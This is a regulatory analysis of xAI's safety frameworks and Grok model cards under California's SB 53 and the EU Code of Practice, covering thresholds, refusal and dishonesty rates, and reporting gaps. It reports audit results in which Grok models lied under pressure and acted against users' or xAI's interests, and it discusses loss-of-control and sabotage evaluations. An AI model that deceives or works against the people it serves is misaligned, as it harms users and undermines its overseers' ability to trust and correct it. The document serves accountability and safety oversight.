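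The EU's Code has similar duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* summarises the commitment as creating, implementing and updating a framework. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires every update to have a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed, with a version number and a date. At least every 12 months after placing a model on the market, a signatory must also assess whether its framework is still adequate and whether it has followed it, and record any lapses and the reasons for them. The Code doesn't require the company to publish the changelog or the assessment, so California's 30-day justification is the only explanation of a change that outsiders are entitled to see.

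### Grok Code Fast 1

In August 2025 xAI published a Risk Management Framework, the predecessor of the December version. Under the August version, xAI could release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries (requests for dangerous knowledge in biology and chemistry) and had a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK.

MASK compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. An answer given under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts a belief the model holds consistently. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

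About a week after publishing the policy, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming tasks. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, reports a MASK dishonesty rate of 71.9%, almost 22 percentage points over xAI's limit. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks AI companies' safety practices, pointed this out in a note added to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. The Information then reported the breach in the week that California's governor signed SB 53. It quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, saying that xAI was violating the policy and "trying to do so quietly".

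xAI didn't acknowledge in the card that it had exceeded its limit. The nearest thing to a reply is the set of reasons it gave there for releasing the model. It didn't expect people to use Grok Code Fast 1 widely as a general assistant, so the MASK result did "not currently pose serious concerns". The model also had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4, so xAI judged the overall risk of misuse and loss of control to be low. It suggested that its safety training might have raised the dishonesty rate, because it teaches the model to answer every query that doesn't show a clear intent to do something prohibited.

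The point about capabilities has some merit. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 22.5% of the challenges in CyBench, a test of hacking skill, and xAI later reported 43% for Grok 4. A model weaker than one already on sale probably adds little danger. But the policy made no exception for weak models or coding models, as AI Lab Watch noted. xAI also weakened its argument about intended use in the same card, where it said it was running most of the Grok 4 evaluations on Grok Code Fast 1 because people could use the model for general chat through the API.

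It's also unclear whether the model met the other limit. xAI reported that the model answered 0% of a broad set of harmful requests, some of them about weapons, but gave no separate rate for restricted biology and chemistry.

None of this broke California law. The governor approved California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, a month after the release, and the law didn't require developers to follow their frameworks until 1 January 2026. The EU's duties already applied to new models, though the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. Whether they included systemic-risk duties for this model depends on its training compute, which xAI didn't give in the card.

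The same conduct today would clearly breach the duty to comply. The ban on misleading statements would be a weaker basis for a case, because xAI published the bad score and never claimed to have met the limit.

Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused another company, OpenAI, of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex contrary to its own safety commitments. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". The watchdog could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published commitments specific enough to check.

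### What changed between December and June

xAI kept both limits, in the same words, when it rewrote the policy as the December version four months after the Grok Code Fast 1 release. It did include a passage under which the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identified. It also described its numbers as thresholds that it "may utilize". xAI could cite both passages in defence of a model that failed a limit, although its statement of the limits themselves, as "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment", has no such qualification.

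| Subject | 30 December 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for biology and chemistry | Answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | None stated |
| Limit for loss of control | Dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK | None stated |
| Risks covered | Malicious use and loss of control | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Release despite a poor result | Conceivable if benefits outweigh the risks | Only if xAI judges the systemic risks acceptable |
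| Cyber offence | xAI's models are weaker than a human professional; xAI relies on its basic refusal policy | Frontier models can already give attackers meaningful help; xAI adds filters and monitoring |
| Attackers considered in security | Motivated non-state actors | Insiders and state-sponsored groups as well |
| Checks that staff follow the framework | Periodic audits by risk owners; anonymous reports by employees | Legal and compliance reviews |
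| SB 53 | xAI states that the framework complies with it | Not mentioned |

The June version is stricter in several ways. xAI no longer says that the benefits of a release could outweigh its risks. It takes cyber offence more seriously and plans its security against stronger attackers.

Most of the removed provisions were ways to check whether xAI follows its framework. In December, xAI made risk owners responsible for periodic audits to enforce the framework, and promised to protect employees from retaliation if they anonymously reported that the company wasn't following it. The June version omits both commitments, although it lists employee escalation as a way to spot incidents. It also omits the two numerical limits, even though xAI had written twice in December that it planned to add further thresholds tied to other benchmarks.

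### Did xAI justify the change?

In the June version of its framework, xAI removed its only measurable conditions for releasing a model and replaced its two risk categories with four. SB 53 doesn't define a material modification, but it's hard to think of a definition that would exclude these changes. Counting from the June version's effective date, xAI had until 30 July 2026 to publish a justification.

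The June version has no changelog and doesn't explain what changed. xAI writes that it may change its approach as it gains experience and that it expects significant changes as its models become more capable, but these statements are about future revisions.

The most likely reason for the changes is that xAI was aligning its framework with the EU's Code. That would explain the new risk categories and much of the new procedure, but not the removal of the numerical limits. The Code calls for measurable tiers, which gave xAI reason to keep those limits or replace them with better ones.

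xAI could have justified the change respectably. AI Lab Watch had argued that MASK mostly measures whether a model lies when its instructions push it to, which has little to do with whether it would pursue goals of its own. It also thought that a limit of 50% was far too lax, partly because a model that isn't lying may be evading the question. Grok 2, for instance, lied in 63% of cases and was honest in only 14%. xAI could have written in a paragraph that it was retiring a poor test, and named the replacement. The duty asks for little more than that.

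The statute doesn't specify where the justification must appear, so a separate notice on xAI's website would be enough if it was clear and conspicuous. Neither the June version nor the cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 mentions one. Unless xAI posted such a notice elsewhere, it has been violating this requirement since the end of July. The June revision is good evidence that xAI did its yearly review of the framework. Outsiders can't check whether xAI sent the AI Office a changelog.

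### Would the newer Groks have met the old limits?

The December limits were in force under SB 53 for six months, and xAI released Grok 4.20 during that time. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a dishonesty rate of 0.27 on a modified version of MASK, down from 0.43 for Grok 4. That is well below the limit of 1 in 2, though xAI doesn't describe the modification. It gave no rate for restricted queries, writing only that its input filter refuses "almost all direct requests" about restricted chemical and biological knowledge. So xAI appears to have met the MASK limit, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it met the limit for restricted queries.

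For Grok 4.5 the reverse is true, because xAI published refusal rates for biology and chemistry. These convert easily into the form of the old limit:

answer rate = 100% − refusal rate

Biology: 100% − 97.9% = 2.1%, or about 1 in 48.

Chemistry: 100% − 96.7% = 3.3%, or about 1 in 30.

The old limit was 5%, so Grok 4.5 passes on both counts. Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous query in both sets. It also rarely complied in xAI's jailbreak tests, in which testers use tricks to get past the safeguards. It complied with 0.04% of standard attacks, 1.0% of long multi-step ones and 3.9% of those in a public suite called StrongREJECT, although these tests cover all kinds of harmful request.

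| Model | Framework in force at release | Answer rate, biology and chemistry | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old limit | | below 5% | below 50% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | No separate figure | 71.9% on MASK |
| Grok 4.20 | 30 December 2025 | No separate figure | 27% on a modified MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | 30 June 2026 | 2.1% and 3.3% | 0.67% on MASK-Rectified |
| Grok 4.6 | 30 June 2026 | 0% and 0% | 1.90% on MASK-Rectified |

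These passes are less solid than they look because xAI measured Grok 4.5's refusals with all safeguards switched on. SpaceXAI writes in the same card that the model "may be" supplemented with filters for biological and chemical weapons, and in the Grok 4.6 card that such filters run on "some deployment surfaces". The old limit applied to systems as xAI deployed them, and a version without the filters might refuse less often than the published rate implies.

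xAI also doesn't say how many queries it used, so a refusal rate of 96.7% could mean 29 refusals out of 30 or 290 out of 300. With only 30 queries, the result would be consistent with a true answer rate as high as 17%. Even if the model refused every query, xAI would need at least 59 queries to rule out, with 95% confidence, a model that answers 1 restricted query in 20, since such a model would refuse 59 in a row about 5% of the time (0.95^59 ≈ 0.05). The old limit applied to the measured rate, so a small sample wouldn't turn a pass into a fail, but it would make the pass much less reassuring.

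Whether Grok 4.6 would meet the old limit also depends on which queries count as restricted. The new refusal figures come from internal suites called Autointent-Bio and Autointent-Chem, and xAI doesn't say how these relate to the old benchmark, which it built with SecureBio. In the December version, xAI defined the restricted steps largely by topic, including laboratory methods for growing or modifying animal-infecting pathogens, whatever the user's purpose. Grok 4.6 refuses queries of that sort less often. On the most severe questions in BioUseBench, an internal set of non-malicious queries that could still help someone build a biological weapon, it refused 90.7% and Grok 4.5 refused 83.3%. The answer rates are therefore 9.3% and 16.7%, both above the old limit.

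That doesn't prove a failure. Unless it stated otherwise, xAI ran the biology tests in that part of the card without its production safeguards, and the filters would presumably catch some of these queries. But the same model could pass or fail the old limit, depending on a definition that xAI no longer publishes.

### Why MASK-Rectified can't be compared with MASK

The dishonesty scores fell from 71.9% to under 2% in a year, but much of that drop may come from a change in the test. For Grok 4.5 and 4.6, xAI used MASK-Rectified, which draws on a dataset derived from MASK but doesn't count a response as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role.

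The correction is defensible because a model that promises mammoths while playing a zoo's marketing assistant may be following its instructions without trying to deceive anyone. But MASK often pressures the model to lie by giving it a role, so a lenient grader could excuse a large share of the responses that the original test would count as lies. xAI doesn't publish how its grader decides that a model knows it is role-playing, or how many responses the grader excused.

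Between Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5, the reported rate fell from 27% to 0.67%, a factor of 40 in about three months. Some of that could be real progress, but it can't be separated from the effect of the new grading because xAI hasn't published a score for either model under the other's rules. If the two tests used the same questions, Grok 4.6 would have breached the old limit only if the correction had excluded lies on at least 48% of them. That seems unlikely given Grok 4.20's result, but a score under the original grading would settle it, and xAI presumably has the responses needed to calculate one.

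xAI has also changed what the score is for. In the Grok 4.5 card it describes the MASK result as a release indicator "rather than a pass/fail result". Under the December version, a rate of 50% or more was supposed to block a release.

Without the limits, the June version contains little that outsiders could catch xAI breaking. xAI itself runs the evaluations and decides whether the risks are acceptable. The Grok 4.20 card includes a test of harmful manipulation and the newer cards don't, but xAI may have run one without reporting it, since it doesn't promise in the June version to publish the results.

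### "Below the FAIF safety thresholds"

In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI writes that the model scores "below the FAIF safety thresholds on dual-use knowledge", meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. It infers that Grok 4.6 would give limited practical help to someone who already has training. The card cites the June version as the source of these thresholds and says it "defines the capability thresholds and associated risk domains". The June version defines the risk domains but contains no capability thresholds.

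xAI could not have meant the December limits either, because those applied to how often a deployed model answered restricted queries and how often it lied, while the tests in this part of the Grok 4.6 card measure what the model knows with its safeguards off. According to AI Lab Watch, an earlier draft of the policy included thresholds for test scores, but xAI never put that draft into effect.

xAI's thresholds must be high, whatever they are. Grok 4.6 remains below the threshold even though it scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. That is about three times the 22.1% that xAI reported for human experts in the Grok Code Fast 1 card. xAI has since cautioned that such baselines probably understate what specialists can do in their own field, but the gap still raises a question about where xAI set the threshold.

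The earlier cards have a milder form of the same problem. xAI wrote that it released Grok 4.20 with safeguards appropriate for "its capability threshold", and described Grok 4.5's dangerous knowledge as "sub-threshold". It didn't state the threshold in either case, but it didn't claim that a particular public document defined one.

Both parts of SB 53's ban on misleading statements could apply to the Grok 4.6 passage, because xAI was describing both the risk of help with biological weapons and its compliance with its own framework. xAI claimed that the June version defines capability thresholds, but the document it cited does not. The claim that the model scored below a threshold could still be true if xAI keeps its thresholds in an unpublished version of the framework.

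xAI would have two defences. It could argue that the error wasn't material, since it printed the test scores beside the claim and readers could judge them for themselves. That is only partly convincing, because a score of 67.4% means little to most readers without a threshold to compare it with, and xAI used the comparison to support its reassurance about risk. It could also rely on good faith. If a fuller framework does contain the thresholds, an employee could reasonably have written that "the FAIF" defines them and linked to the public file by mistake. If no thresholds exist anywhere, it's hard to see how the statement could have been reasonable.

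The public evidence justifies an inquiry but doesn't establish a violation. A regulator could settle most of the question by asking xAI for the thresholds it had in mind and for proof that they existed before it published the card on 12 August 2026.

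## Do xAI's model cards satisfy California's transparency report?

xAI has published cards for Grok 4.20, Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 since SB 53 took effect, and none of them contains everything the law requires. The Grok 4.20 card comes closest. The other two are several times as long but omit some of the simplest items, including the languages the model supports and a way to contact the company. They also tell readers less about catastrophic risk, although xAI presents both models as able to take on larger tasks on their own than earlier ones. And xAI released Grok 4.5 six days before the date on its card.

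### What the report must contain

The California Legislature set out the contents in two lists. Every frontier developer must give:

- its website;
- a way for a person to communicate with it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

A large frontier developer must also summarise:

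- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
- the other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements for that model.

The developer must publish the report clearly and conspicuously on its own website, before or at the same time as it deploys the model. A model card that contains the required information is enough, so xAI doesn't need a document titled "transparency report". An incomplete card can be a violation, as can a missing one, because the penalty section, California Legislature's *California § 22757.15* (2025), applies to a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document".

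The law sets a low standard for the quality of transparency reports. An analysis for the California Assembly described the bill as a "very light-touch approach", and the statute encourages but does not require developers to match industry best practice. That is a good reason to read the word "summaries" generously, but it doesn't excuse a developer that leaves an item out.

### The three cards, field by field

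| Required item | Grok 4.20 (7 April) | Grok 4.5 (14 July, revised 20 July) | Grok 4.6 (12 August, revised 17 August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Met: x.ai | Met, through links to x.ai pages | Met, through links to x.ai pages |
| Way to contact xAI | Met: an email address | Unmet | Unmet |
| Release date | Unmet: already "publicly available", with no date | Unmet: the cover date is six days after launch | Met, if the cover date counts |
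| Supported languages | Partly met: five named, "several dozen others" mentioned | Unmet | Unmet |
| Kinds of output | Met: text, plus images through a separate tool | Partly met: "primarily" text, output not specified | Met: text |
| Intended uses | Met | Met | Met |
| Restrictions on use | Met | Met | Met |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Results | Met, with one error | Partly met | Partly met |
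| Extent of third-party involvement | Met, briefly | Unmet | Partly met: mainly cyber |
| Other steps under the framework | Partly met | Partly met: safeguards described, framework not mentioned | Partly met |
| Published before or with deployment | Doubtful | Unmet | Probably met |

Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7 aren't in the table because it is unclear whether xAI has published cards for them.

The Grok 4.20 card has headings for "Supported languages", "Supported output modalities" and "Intended uses and restrictions", which match the statute's list so closely that xAI probably consulted it when writing them. By July xAI had switched to a new template. SpaceXAI writes that the Grok 4.5 card's primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities, whereas xAI wrote in April that it was assessing Grok 4.20's "safety profile". In the Grok 4.6 card, results on coding, office work, engineering, AI research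 and search take up 21 pages, and all the safety results take up 11. The change came at about the same time as the June framework, in which xAI also dropped its references to SB 53.

### Languages and contact details

The Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards name languages only in describing the tests. xAI wrote harmful requests in English and translated them into Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian to check whether the model refuses them. The cards don't list the languages the model supports. A reader might infer support for those six, but the full list is presumably much longer, since xAI claimed several dozen for Grok 4.20.

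This omission has some bearing on safety. xAI named Hindi among Grok 4.20's main languages, but its refusal test for that model used the same six languages, which don't include Hindi. Readers can see that xAI hadn't reported testing refusals in Hindi because the card lists both the main languages and the test languages. The later cards don't list the main languages, so readers can't use them to make the same comparison.

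The contact requirement is even easier to meet. The April card gives a press address, media@x.ai, for all inquiries, which is enough because SB 53 requires only a mechanism for contacting the company. The newer cards give no contact information, not even a link to a contact page, which a lenient regulator might accept. The public can still reach xAI through its website, which has a contact page and a *Trust & Safety* page that invites people to report safety problems, but SB 53 requires the report itself to contain this information. xAI could fix both omissions by adding two sentences.

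### Do scores and a sentence make a summary?

SB 53 lists the assessments and their results as separate items, so a table of scores covers only part of what it requires. The law defines catastrophic risk by its outcome, such as more than 50 deaths from one incident, while a benchmark measures a model's ability. To judge the risk from a benchmark score, a developer has to consider who might misuse the ability, what else that person would need, and how much the safeguards would hinder them. A summary can cover this in a paragraph, but it should include the developer's conclusion about the risk.

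xAI did this for Grok 4.20. For weapons, hacking and manipulation in turn, it described how a model could cause harm, how it tested for this, and what it made of the result. Grok 4.20 solved 53% of the challenges in the hacking test CyBench, up from 43% for Grok 4, and xAI concluded that the model didn't substantially increase cyber risk because other companies' models were at least as capable. That reasoning is open to challenge, since a model no stronger than its rivals can still add to the danger if it is easier to misuse. But the reasoning is there to challenge. xAI also printed human scores next to the model's, and it reported adding input filters in response to the biology and chemistry results.

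The card misstates a result in the part where accuracy matters most. xAI writes that Grok 4.20 does worse than the human baseline on CloningScenarios, a test of multi-step genetic cloning problems, but in xAI's own table the model scores 67% and the humans 60%. This looks like a slip rather than an attempt to mislead, and the correct figures are on the previous page, but a reader who relied on the prose would underestimate the model.

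The newer cards are less thorough. On biology and chemistry, xAI gives scores from half a dozen or more tests, without human baselines, and concludes only that Grok 4.6 offers "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". It bases this on unpublished thresholds. It draws no conclusion about people without training, who have the most to gain from expert-level help, which is the danger SB 53 describes. Still, this is a conclusion about risk, and under a light-touch law a court could well accept it as a summary for biological and chemical weapons. For radiological and nuclear weapons, xAI reports that the model refuses 97.9% of the time but gives no information about the model's knowledge.

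On hacking, xAI reaches no conclusion about catastrophic risk in the Grok 4.6 card. It writes that the gains over Grok 4.5 are mostly in defence and that the abilities are most useful to defenders. The scores give that some support. The model improved by 9.3 percentage points at fixing insecure code and by 4.6 points at exploiting real vulnerabilities in web applications. But they can't carry the argument alone, as the CyberGym results show. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities:

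| Card | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 card | 80.4% | |
| Grok 4.6 card | 79.0% | 79.7% |

SpaceXAI reports a gain of 0.7 points from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6. But the score it now gives Grok 4.5 is 1.4 points lower than in the previous card, and it doesn't explain why. Compared with the older score, Grok 4.6 is slightly worse. A reader can't tell from numbers like these whether the model could carry out a destructive attack without supervision. xAI presumably assessed this before release, and the law requires a summary of that assessment.

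### Loss of control

The largest gap in the newer cards concerns a model evading human control, the third kind of catastrophe in SB 53's definition. For Grok 4.20, xAI ran an automated audit in which a testing tool builds scenarios that pressure the model to behave badly. The model acted against the user's interests in 14% of the relevant scenarios and against xAI's in 4%, down from 23% and 12% for Grok 4. xAI also reported that when the scenario's system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 went along with it 32% of the time, twice Grok 4's rate.

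Neither the Grok 4.5 nor the Grok 4.6 card includes an audit of this kind. The closest tests measure whether the model lies under pressure and whether it abandons correct answers to agree with the user. xAI groups them under "Behaviors" and says they concern reliability, neutrality and controllability, but it doesn't connect them to any scenario in which people lose control of the model.

Meanwhile, the models have become more independent. xAI reports that it had an early version of Grok 4.6 optimise the software that runs xAI's chat service. In five hours, the model tried 297 possible optimisations and proposed seven code changes, three of which now run in the live product. xAI presents this as evidence that the model is useful, and it required the model to verify that the gains were real. A test for sabotage would be most informative when a model is doing this kind of work.

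The June framework, in force for both models, lists loss of control as one of its four risks and requires evaluation before release. If xAI assessed that risk and left the assessment out of the cards, it didn't publish the summary that SB 53 requires. If it didn't assess the risk, it had nothing to summarise but failed to follow its own framework. xAI's best answer would be that its tests for lying and flattery were the assessment. The cards would then be complete on this point, but xAI would be admitting how little the assessment involved.

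None of the three cards records that xAI judged the risks acceptable, or who approved the release. This information would naturally belong under the last item on California's list, other steps taken to fulfil the framework. The Grok 4.20 card comes closest, giving xAI's view that the model posed no significantly greater risk than earlier models once its safeguards were in place. The cards do describe the safeguards in reasonable detail, and those are steps under the framework, so a partial verdict seems fair for all three.

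### What outsiders tested

SB 53 requires developers to disclose the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, but not their names or findings, and xAI gives few of either. However, the ordinary meaning of "extent" includes at least which risks the evaluators examined and how much access they had.

For Grok 4.20, xAI gave outside evaluators an early version of the model. They tested which requests it refuses, with a focus on catastrophic risk, and audited it for deception and scheming. They didn't test the released version, and xAI doesn't say how many evaluators there were, how long they had or what they found. xAI probably still satisfies the statute because it discloses which risks the evaluators examined.

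The Grok 4.6 card covers outside cyber testing in one sentence, which says that xAI gave third parties an "unrestricted configuration" of the model and that they "corroborated" xAI's own results on cyber capabilities. xAI doesn't say which tests the evaluators ran, whether they finished before release, or how much of its work they checked. They could have repeated one benchmark in an afternoon or spent a month trying to break into networks with the model. I would count this as partial compliance for cyber, since xAI has at least disclosed that outsiders had strong access.

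The card has only one outside result on other risks, the radiological and nuclear refusal test, which the data company Scale AI ran. xAI doesn't say whether anyone outside the company examined the risks from biological weapons, chemical weapons or loss of control.

xAI is happy to name outsiders elsewhere. It thanks fourteen evaluation partners at the end of the card, and apart from Scale AI they all worked on tests of how useful the model is for coding, office work or engineering. Its cyber evaluators may have asked for anonymity, and the law allows that. It's harder to see why the company couldn't describe what they did, especially as SpaceXAI claimed "extensive post-deployment and third-party testing" in its launch post the same day.

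In the Grok 4.5 card, xAI credits outside companies with running several coding and office benchmarks but mentions no outside assessment of catastrophic risk. If there was none, xAI could have met the disclosure requirement with one sentence saying so. Readers can't tell from the card whether outsiders assessed these risks without being credited or didn't assess them at all.

### Grok 4.5's late card

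Axios reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on Wednesday 8 July 2026. Peers's briefing for The Information, *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, also dates it to a Wednesday. *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026) dates the public launch to 9 July and reports that it came without a model card. That article is a weak source by itself because its publisher, Forkast, credits it to a "Forkast mind", apparently an AI writer.

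xAI's own documents point to the same conclusion. The first version of the Grok 4.5 card bears the date 14 July. The EU training summary bears the date 8 July and gives 14 July as the day the model would reach the European market. So xAI seems to have launched Grok 4.5 elsewhere first, followed with Europe six days later, and dated the card to the European launch.

California's deadline doesn't depend on Europe. Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Records 3-Day Slide* reports that Grok 4.5 was on sale from the start, at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Selling the model counts as deployment under SB 53, not as a trial for evaluators, so a report published six days later was not published "concurrently".

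xAI's remaining defence would be that it had already published the required information somewhere else on its website, perhaps in the launch post. The statute would allow that, since it cares about contents and not titles. But the earlier text would have had to include the risk summaries, and even the card that followed lacked a contact address and a list of languages. On the available evidence, xAI missed the deadline.

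The version of the card online on 14 July was also less reliable than the current one. In it, SpaceXAI stated that the model had taken a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology and chemistry knowledge with its safeguards on. In the 20 July revision, SpaceXAI reported the same scores, 90.9% and 87.3%, but stated that the tests in that part of the card ran without safeguards. The original description was probably wrong. The difference matters because a score with safeguards on shows what an ordinary user could get out of the model.

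The revision also corrected an unfair comparison on CyberGym. In the first version, Grok 4.5 ran without restrictions and came top of the three models shown, while Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored zero because it refused the tasks. The revision used unrestricted scores for the other models too, and Grok 4.5 came third of six. But it also introduced an error. It listed Grok 4.5's score on a search test as 38.4%, which is the model's result on an unrelated test. The first version had 85.3%. xAI did not include a changelog with these changes. It included one when it revised the Grok 4.6 card in August, but that changelog omitted the old figures.

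The timing is less clear for the other two models. xAI writes in the card for Grok 4.20 that the model was available to the public "as of writing", which suggests that xAI released it before the card. The card has no release date, so readers can't tell whether the gap was an hour or several weeks.

The Grok 4.6 model card and launch post are both dated 12 August. However, Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) describes the model as the second release in a row to ship without a card. Forkast may have missed the card, since the launch post links to xAI's general safety page but not to the card. If so, that raises a separate question of whether xAI published the card "conspicuously". xAI probably met the timing requirement, though the date on the card doesn't prove when the file went online.

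The six-day delay was an improvement on 2025, when Grok 4 apparently went about six weeks without a model card and publishing one was only an industry custom.

### Models without a card

xAI doesn't need a card for every product with a new name. Much depends on whether the product contains a new or substantially modified model.

xAI's fast variants of 2026 probably don't need their own transparency reports, because they appear to be the same models running with more hardware allocated to them. xAI charges twice the normal price for the fast version of Grok 4.6. For Grok 4.7, Finance.ua's *SpaceXAI випустила Grok 4.7 для програмування та складних робочих завдань* reports a version that answers about twice as quickly at twice the price, available only in Cursor and Grok Build. A smaller model would normally be cheaper, as Grok 4 Fast was in 2025, when it had its own card. Grok Build, xAI's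 coding agent, isn't a separate model. It ran on Grok 4.5 and then Grok 4.6, and xAI states in both cards that the general safety results apply to it.

The image and voice products are also unlikely to qualify. SB 53 covers only foundation models above the compute limit, and a foundation model must be designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. An image generator would probably not meet that definition, and xAI has published nothing to suggest that its generator exceeds the compute limit. A voice product built on one of the large Grok models would be a closer case, because any compute used for the original model counts towards the total.

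Regular updates are harder to classify. Asianet Newsable also reports that Musk promised users would notice a meaningful improvement every week in Grok Build with Grok 4.5. The card stays accurate if xAI improves only the software around the model, but if xAI retrains the model each week, the card's results, which xAI says come from the "final deployed checkpoint", soon describe a model that customers no longer use. At some point the changes would add up to a substantial modification. xAI was supposed to explain in its framework how it decides when that happens, but it hasn't.

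Grok 4.3 looks more like a real omission. Google Cloud listed it as xAI's latest flagship from 27 May 2026, but xAI doesn't appear to have published its own model card for it. Google labelled the release a "preview", but let each customer send up to 100 requests and 540,000 input tokens a minute, which is access for use and not just for evaluation. Google's page points to a model card in Google's catalogue, but the statute requires the developer to publish on its own website.

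Whether xAI broke the law here depends on how it made Grok 4.3. If xAI built it from Grok 4, the compute used to train Grok 4 counts toward its total. Epoch AI estimates that compute at about five times California's threshold, and a new flagship would be hard to present as a trivial modification. If xAI trained Grok 4.3 separately as a smaller model, it might fall below the threshold and need no report. xAI could settle this by publishing the compute figure.

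Grok 4.7 leaves less room for argument. It uses a "new, larger base model" than Grok 4.6, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), so it's a new model on any reading of the statute. It also needs less benefit of the doubt on compute. The rough calculation for Grok 4.5 and 4.6, with 1.5 trillion parameters, came to 9 × 10^25 operations. With the same amount of training text and every parameter active, the limit corresponds to

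10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^13) ≈ 1.67 × 10^12 parameters,

so a model only 11% larger would cross it even before counting the longer reinforcement learning run that xAI describes. xAI therefore owed a complete report by 21 September, the day it launched the model. If a card went up that day, it should be judged by the same eleven items. If none did, xAI will have committed a more serious breach than it did with Grok 4.5, where the public at least got the assessment within a week.

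## Does xAI meet the EU's duty to report on each model's risks?

Only xAI and the AI Office know whether xAI has delivered a Model Report for any Grok model. The model cards are the best public evidence of what such a report might contain. They cover the Code's four risks unevenly. For Grok 4.5 and 4.6, xAI tested biological, chemical and cyber abilities at some length, but tested loss of control only indirectly. It published no test of harmful manipulation for either model. It also doesn't seem to have tested Grok 4.6's dangerous abilities at its highest effort setting. If the Model Reports contain no more than the cards, the reports fall well short of the Code.

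### What goes into a Model Report

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* compares the Model Report to a model card and explains that it shows how a company applied its framework to a particular model. The comparison only goes so far, because the Model Report is for a regulator, who needs to judge whether the release was justified. According to the chapter's text on the Future of Life Institute's site, the report must contain:

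- a description of the model, including its architecture, training and abilities, how people use it, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt;
- the reasons for going ahead, including a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, the safety margins, the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and an account of how the company made the decision;
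- the risk assessment, with estimates of probability and severity, all relevant test results and methods, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test;
- the safeguards and their limitations, and the security measures that protect the model;
- an outline of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any;
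- anything about the model that changes the wider risk landscape, such as a new architecture that makes powerful models much cheaper to train.

The random samples of transcripts let the regulator check why a model got its score. A model can fail a hacking task because it lacks the skill, it refused, or the test software crashed, and only the transcript shows which.

The Grok cards describe the training, uses, test results and safeguards, but they leave out most of xAI's reasons for releasing the models. xAI gives no safety margin and no condition that would make it reconsider a release. Grok 4.6 complied with standard jailbreak attacks less often than Grok 4.5, but the compliance rate on the StrongREJECT suite rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. If xAI had told the AI Office in July what compliance rate would undermine its justification for release, the office could check whether the August figure exceeded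 it.

### When the reports were due

A signatory must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the EU market, which for Grok 4.5 was 14 July 2026. The office can accept a report up to 15 business days late if it believes the company is acting in good faith. In that case the company must immediately send an interim version with its reasons for going ahead and any changes to the risk landscape. With the full extension, xAI's report on Grok 4.5 was due in early August, within days of the Commission gaining its enforcement powers.

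SpaceXAI's *Public summary of training content* (2026) describes Grok 4.6 as a fine-tuning of Grok 4.5, so xAI could probably update the existing report instead of writing a new one. But a company that deliberately makes a material change to a model still has to finish the updated report, and the full risk assessment behind it, before the changed version goes on sale. xAI had 29 days between the two European launches, though it could reuse any parts of the Grok 4.5 assessment that were still appropriate.

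Grok 4.7 has a new and larger base model, so it needed a full assessment before its release in Europe. Deutscher reported that it launched with long-horizon processing and safety upgrades, both relevant to a Model Report. Grok 4.8 will probably need its own assessment too. Musk said in November that it had completed pre-training, according to IBTimes UK.

The Code also requires companies to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Grok 4.5's update would be due by January 2027, but that deadline may no longer apply because xAI has already released two stronger models.

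### Why the public may never see one

The AI Office must treat the reports as confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act. Confidentiality makes sense because a full Model Report contains details of the model's architecture, its security measures, the weaknesses of its safeguards and the company's plans for the next six months, which would be useful to attackers and competitors. But the Code lets a company deliver its report through a public link, so xAI could publish the full report.

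The public version is a summary, which signatories must publish only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". It must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) paraphrases the condition as publication needed to reduce risks, but the Code also covers publication needed to assess them. That makes it easier to argue for a summary, because outside researchers need to know what the company tested to point out a risk it missed. xAI could reply that the AI Office already has the full report and that independent evaluators can examine the model directly. The Code gives no criteria for deciding whether a summary is necessary, and the company makes that decision first, so a missing summary isn't clearly a breach.

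If a summary was necessary, the cards would be adequate for biological, chemical and cyber risks but not for loss of control or manipulation.

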